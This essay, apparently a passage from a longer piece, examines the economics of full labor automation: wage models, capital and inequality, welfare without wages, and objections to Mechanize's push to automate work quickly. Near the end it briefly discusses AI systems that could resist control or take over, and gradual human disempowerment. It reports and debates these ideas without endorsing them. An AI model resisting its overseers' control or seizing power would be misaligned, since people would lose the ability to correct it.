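The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to that test. It uses freelance projects that clients had paid for, and reviewers judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time passed on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

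This is much faster progress than a date of 2045 would suggest. FutureSearch, which tracks predictions of when AI will match people in all areas, found that every forecaster who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The index still covers a narrow part of the economy. Freelance projects have a brief and a finished product, while most employees have continuing duties, colleagues and changing priorities. At a score of 41.3 percent, a client would also have to find and redo the more than half of projects that fell short, and the score doesn't account for that extra work. The index includes no physical work, so even a perfect score would leave people doing the roughly 70 percent of American work that Sevilla and Edelman think software alone can't do.

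## Who would receive the money, and the case against hurrying

The share of the $60 trillion that AI companies could collect depends on how hard they compete. Suppose a bookkeeper costs a firm $50,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work for $5,000 in chips and electricity. A lab with no competitors could charge almost $50,000. If there were five equally good systems on the market, the price would fall toward $5,000. The firm and its rivals would then each save about $45,000, but competition between them would pass much of the saving on to customers through lower prices.

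At the same ratio, AI that did $60 trillion worth of work would sell for about $6 trillion, nearly all of which would cover running costs. Employers and customers would keep the other $54 trillion. A lab with a clearly better model could charge more. Every lab could charge more if chips were scarce, though the chips' owners would then take much of the extra money.

Actual revenue is still tiny compared with the $60 trillion wage bill. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, or about 0.1 percent of the wage bill. This probably understates how much work the company's models do, because AI usually costs less than the labor it replaces. If it cost a tenth as much, $68 billion would buy $680 billion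 worth of work, a little over 1 percent of the total. Anthropic also made an operating loss that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing contracts, so a good part of its revenue went to the owners of chips.

### When computing power sets the wage

Owners of computing power also do best in the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing and that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any paid work given enough computing power.

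Computing power still has a price in this model, because a chip that is doing a nurse's work can't design drugs at the same time. Suppose the computing power needed to replace one nurse could earn $40,000 a year elsewhere. A hospital would not pay a nurse more than that, since renting the computing power would be cheaper. Competition between hospitals would stop the wage from falling much lower. Labor's share of income then has a ceiling:

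labor share ≤ H / (Q + H).

When the economy has nine times the computing power it would take to reproduce all human work, workers get at most a tenth of all income, and at 999 times they get at most a thousandth. Restrepo expects people to keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but the cost of automating those jobs would still cap their pay.

A tiny share of a huge income can be a lot of money. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and raise the economy's total output. But a competitive economy would already be producing as much as it could, so wages couldn't be lower. If the proof applied to the real world, workers as a group would keep their $60 trillion, and the owners of AI would earn their money from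 additional output.

The proof assumes that labor and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Farmers in an AI-free zone would also need land, and they might have to outbid a data center for it. The result also covers only workers' total pay. Restrepo shows that when software improves suddenly, some workers' pay can drop abruptly once AI learns the last task that only they could do.

### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

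Scarce land is central to a gloomier argument that one of Mechanize's founders made three months before the launch. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guessed that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive was one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Barnett's short-run concern is that AI workers could multiply faster than the railroads, factories and other equipment they need. In the earlier worked example, ten times as much labor with the same equipment cut the wage by 60 percent. But AI could also help to build equipment and invent better methods, so Barnett thinks wages may well hold up or rise for many years. The long-run concern is that nobody can build more land:

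Y = A · L^a · K^b · N^c, with a + b + c = 1.

N is natural resources, and c is the share of income that goes to their owners. If labor and capital both grow by a factor of s while N stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of s^(−c).

This effect is weak at today's values. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put natural resources' share of income at about 5 percent. With c = 0.05, a thousandfold increase in labor and capital lowers the wage by only 29 percent, and better technology could easily make up for that. The effect would become strong if resources grew so scarce that their owners took most income, which Trammell and Patel think may be a long way off.

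Barnett answers that technology can't improve forever. Even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect a limit eventually, but it is weak evidence about the next 100 years unless growth is very fast. At 30 percent a year, output would grow about 250-billion-fold in a century, so the argument is most convincing to people who share the founders' growth forecast.

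A common reply to Barnett is that people would still have a comparative advantage, meaning that they would give up less than AI by doing certain tasks. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or paint 10 portraits in an hour, and a person can manage one of either. To paint a portrait, the person gives up one report and the AI gives up ten, so the person should paint. But if an hour of AI time costs $1, then a portrait sells for 10 cents, which is all the person earns in an hour. Barnett is right that comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do but not a wage they can live on.

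Demand for human-made services is a better reason for hope. If buyers insisted on a human priest, athlete or therapist, no amount of computing power could replace them. If output grew tenfold, to $1,000 trillion, and people spent 5 percent of it on such services, that would be $50 trillion, equal to most of today's wage bill. Barnett accepts that these preferences could support wages and says his probability estimates account for them. Restrepo is more doubtful and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a tireless team of superhuman experts was available.

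Trammell argues that economic theory alone can't settle whether wages would rise or fall. Almost every model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly lower labor's share of it. The wage depends on which effect is larger. One of Trammell's examples, with the technology terms set to 1, is

Y = (√K + √L)².

Capital can produce everything on its own here, but people and machines still help each other a little. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With 100 units of capital, output is 121 and the wage is 11, although labor's share has dropped from 50 percent to 9 percent. Other assumptions give other results:

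| If labor and capital both double | AI and people still help each other a little | AI replaces people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Uncertain | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Uncertain |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's long-run argument belongs in the top right cell. Many people reach the same conclusion by asking why anyone would hire them when a robot could do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that a kilowatt-hour would produce a great deal in such a world, so it could become expensive.

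Wages could also fall in a way the table leaves out. If robots became productive enough on their own, investors might stop buying tools for human workers and put all their money into robots. In the comments, Barnett noted that the two analyses name almost the same conditions for falling wages. Trammell replied that he could be the more pessimistic of the two, because investment might shift in this way.

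### Living without wages

The founders accept that wages would probably collapse but expect most people to be much better off. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people would live on investments, rent and government payments. They compare the change to the end of child labor, when machines made families rich enough to send their children to school. They also note that rich countries have raised social spending from less than 10 percent of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent today.

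Mechanize calls a tenfold rise in output a "very conservative" estimate. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, it calculates, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. The payments are affordable on those assumptions. Paying about 265 million adults $150,000 each would cost $40 trillion, or 14 percent of a US output of $290 trillion, and federal taxes already take about 17 percent of output.

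The harder assumption is that revenue would keep pace. The US government gets about a third of its revenue from payroll taxes and much of the rest from income tax on wages. If wages collapsed, it would have to tax capital instead, but Trammell and Patel point out that investors can send new money to a country with lower taxes. Reinvesting profits this way would give the low-tax country twice as much capital as the other in around a decade at a 5 percent return, but in only a year at a 100 percent return. They conclude that taxing capital heavily would require international agreement, and that countries would have even more reason than now to break it.

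Barnett and colleagues present Qatar as an example of what the future could look like. Migrants make up about 94 percent of its workforce, while citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. The founders compare AI systems to the migrants and people to the citizens. But Qatar can afford this largely because its state controls enormous gas reserves, and it limits most welfare benefits to citizens. The comparison therefore fits people whose government can tax the owners of AI.

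### People and countries with little capital

According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. About half the wealth of the poorer half is real estate, usually their own homes. A modest house would still provide shelter in an automated economy, but it would earn none of the profits from robots or data centers. Barnett and colleagues expect even small amounts of capital to be enough for a comfortable retirement. That is plausible for someone with an index fund, but much less so for someone whose only asset is partial equity in a house.

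In the past, inequality of this kind has tended to correct itself. Trammell and Patel explain that when the rich bought more hammers, the return on each hammer fell and the workers who used them earned more. Robots that need no workers would break this mechanism. People who saved more or found better investments could then pull further ahead for generations. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel suggest that it could reach 0.95 even if everyone saved and invested equally well from then on. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

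The prospects for sharing the money are worse between countries than within them. Poor countries have caught up by bringing in machines that make their plentiful labor more productive, and full automation would remove the advantage of having that labor. The founders limit their reassurance to "citizens of high-income democracies", but $42 trillion of the $60 trillion they count in world wages is earned outside the United States, much of it in countries that aren't high-income democracies. People in those countries could lose their wages to AI that a foreign government taxes for the benefit of its own citizens.

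The founders rely on governments continuing to redistribute, even in rich democracies. They argue that the rich have little control over politics, because the rich would otherwise have abolished progressive taxes and cut welfare long ago. This is good evidence about societies that depend on workers, who can strike and whose taxes pay for the state, but weaker evidence about a society that doesn't need workers. The child labor comparison is also weaker evidence about such a society, because the children who stopped working had parents who still earned wages.

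Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, points to countries whose governments are funded by oil instead of taxes. Many of them treat their people badly, and Drago thinks the exceptions exist mostly because citizens could credibly threaten the state. Drago also notes that Barnett warned in his January essay that people might lose their wealth "through expropriation or through violent revolution", a caveat missing from *Life after work*.

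Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics. They argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work. They also think ordinary people might keep some political power even if nobody needed their labor, because they could still cause damage, though that is an uncomfortable basis for a welfare state. They don't claim that democracy would survive by default.

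### Objections to "as soon as possible"

Mechanize's launch announcement promised to realize the benefits of full automation "as soon as possible", and several critics objected to the hurry. Mowshowitz (2025) collected their reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, expected "a huge loss for most humans" and said that automating labor would also contribute directly to runaway AI progress.

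The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the founders had no sensible answer to gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence as companies and governments come to rely on AI instead of people. This could happen without an AI system rebelling or a billionaire seizing power. The founders' plan for life after work is vulnerable to it, since people who depend on government payments need a government that responds to them.

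Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, partly defended Mechanize. He thought automating particular tasks was a step toward more specialized AI, which he preferred to general superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the announcement described one of the least specialized AI products he had ever heard a company pitch. The ability to manage long projects with unclear goals, coordinate with others and recover from setbacks is useful in almost any job, including AI research. Google later reportedly hired Mechanize's engineers to improve its models' programming, which supports Ngo's point because AI labs use that skill to build their next models.

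Mowshowitz thinks the disagreement depends mainly on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Automating ordinary work could bring large benefits in the meantime if it is decades away, as the founders believed, but if it is close, the same training data would shorten the time left to prepare. The faster progress of 2026 makes this objection stronger than it was when Mechanize launched.

Besiroglu and Erdil answered some of these criticisms on Patel's podcast, which Mowshowitz summarizes. They said growth is good for people and wages should rise before they fall. They put more weight on people alive today than on future generations, and they argued delay costs lives. But they weren't sure whether speeding up AI made a good outcome more or less likely.

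About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI ended all deaths the moment it arrived, getting it a year sooner would save at most those 60 million. Raising the risk of human extinction by less than one percentage point would cancel that gain, even for someone who cared only about people alive today. Anyone who argues for hurrying in order to save lives therefore has to be confident that hurrying adds almost no risk.

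The founders defend that confidence in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The founders say the book offers almost no evidence from real AI systems. They expect AI to become powerful gradually, passing through a stage at which it can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that stage, as they have with cars, planes and earlier language models.

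This is a reasonable answer to anyone certain of disaster, but it doesn't address Kulveit's concern, which applies even if every AI system does what its owner wants. It is also hard to reconcile with hurrying, because developers need time between generations of AI to learn from their mistakes.

### Whether anyone could change the outcome

The founders also defend their work by arguing that full automation will happen whatever they do. *The future of AI is already written*, an essay of theirs that Drago quotes, argues that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. Part of their evidence is that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracies independently. They concede that countries have restricted nuclear power, but explain that other sources of energy were available. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries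 built them. The founders expect AI that replaces workers to be similarly hard to resist, because it will outcompete AI that only assists workers.

Drago replies that the Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on toys, yet never used it for transport. Drago's better example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported while it was too expensive to compete, until larger production brought the price down. Drago wants the same early support for AI that helps people do their jobs, and co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that works on it. But solar panels replaced coal by producing the same electricity at a competitive price. An assistant that needs a human worker has to compete with a system that saves the worker's whole wage, and Drago admits there is no guarantee it can compete.

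Even if automation is inevitable, its results could be bad. *Water Above the Ocean* also says that technology largely determines how societies develop, and gives this as the reason to worry about AI. Governments that don't need their citizens' work would have less reason to treat them well.

Even if the founders are right that full automation is inevitable, that doesn't justify hurrying, because they still present the timing as a choice. If Mechanize brought full automation forward by one month, the world would gain about $5 trillion by the founders' measure, but governments would have one month less to work out how to tax capital and support people without wages.
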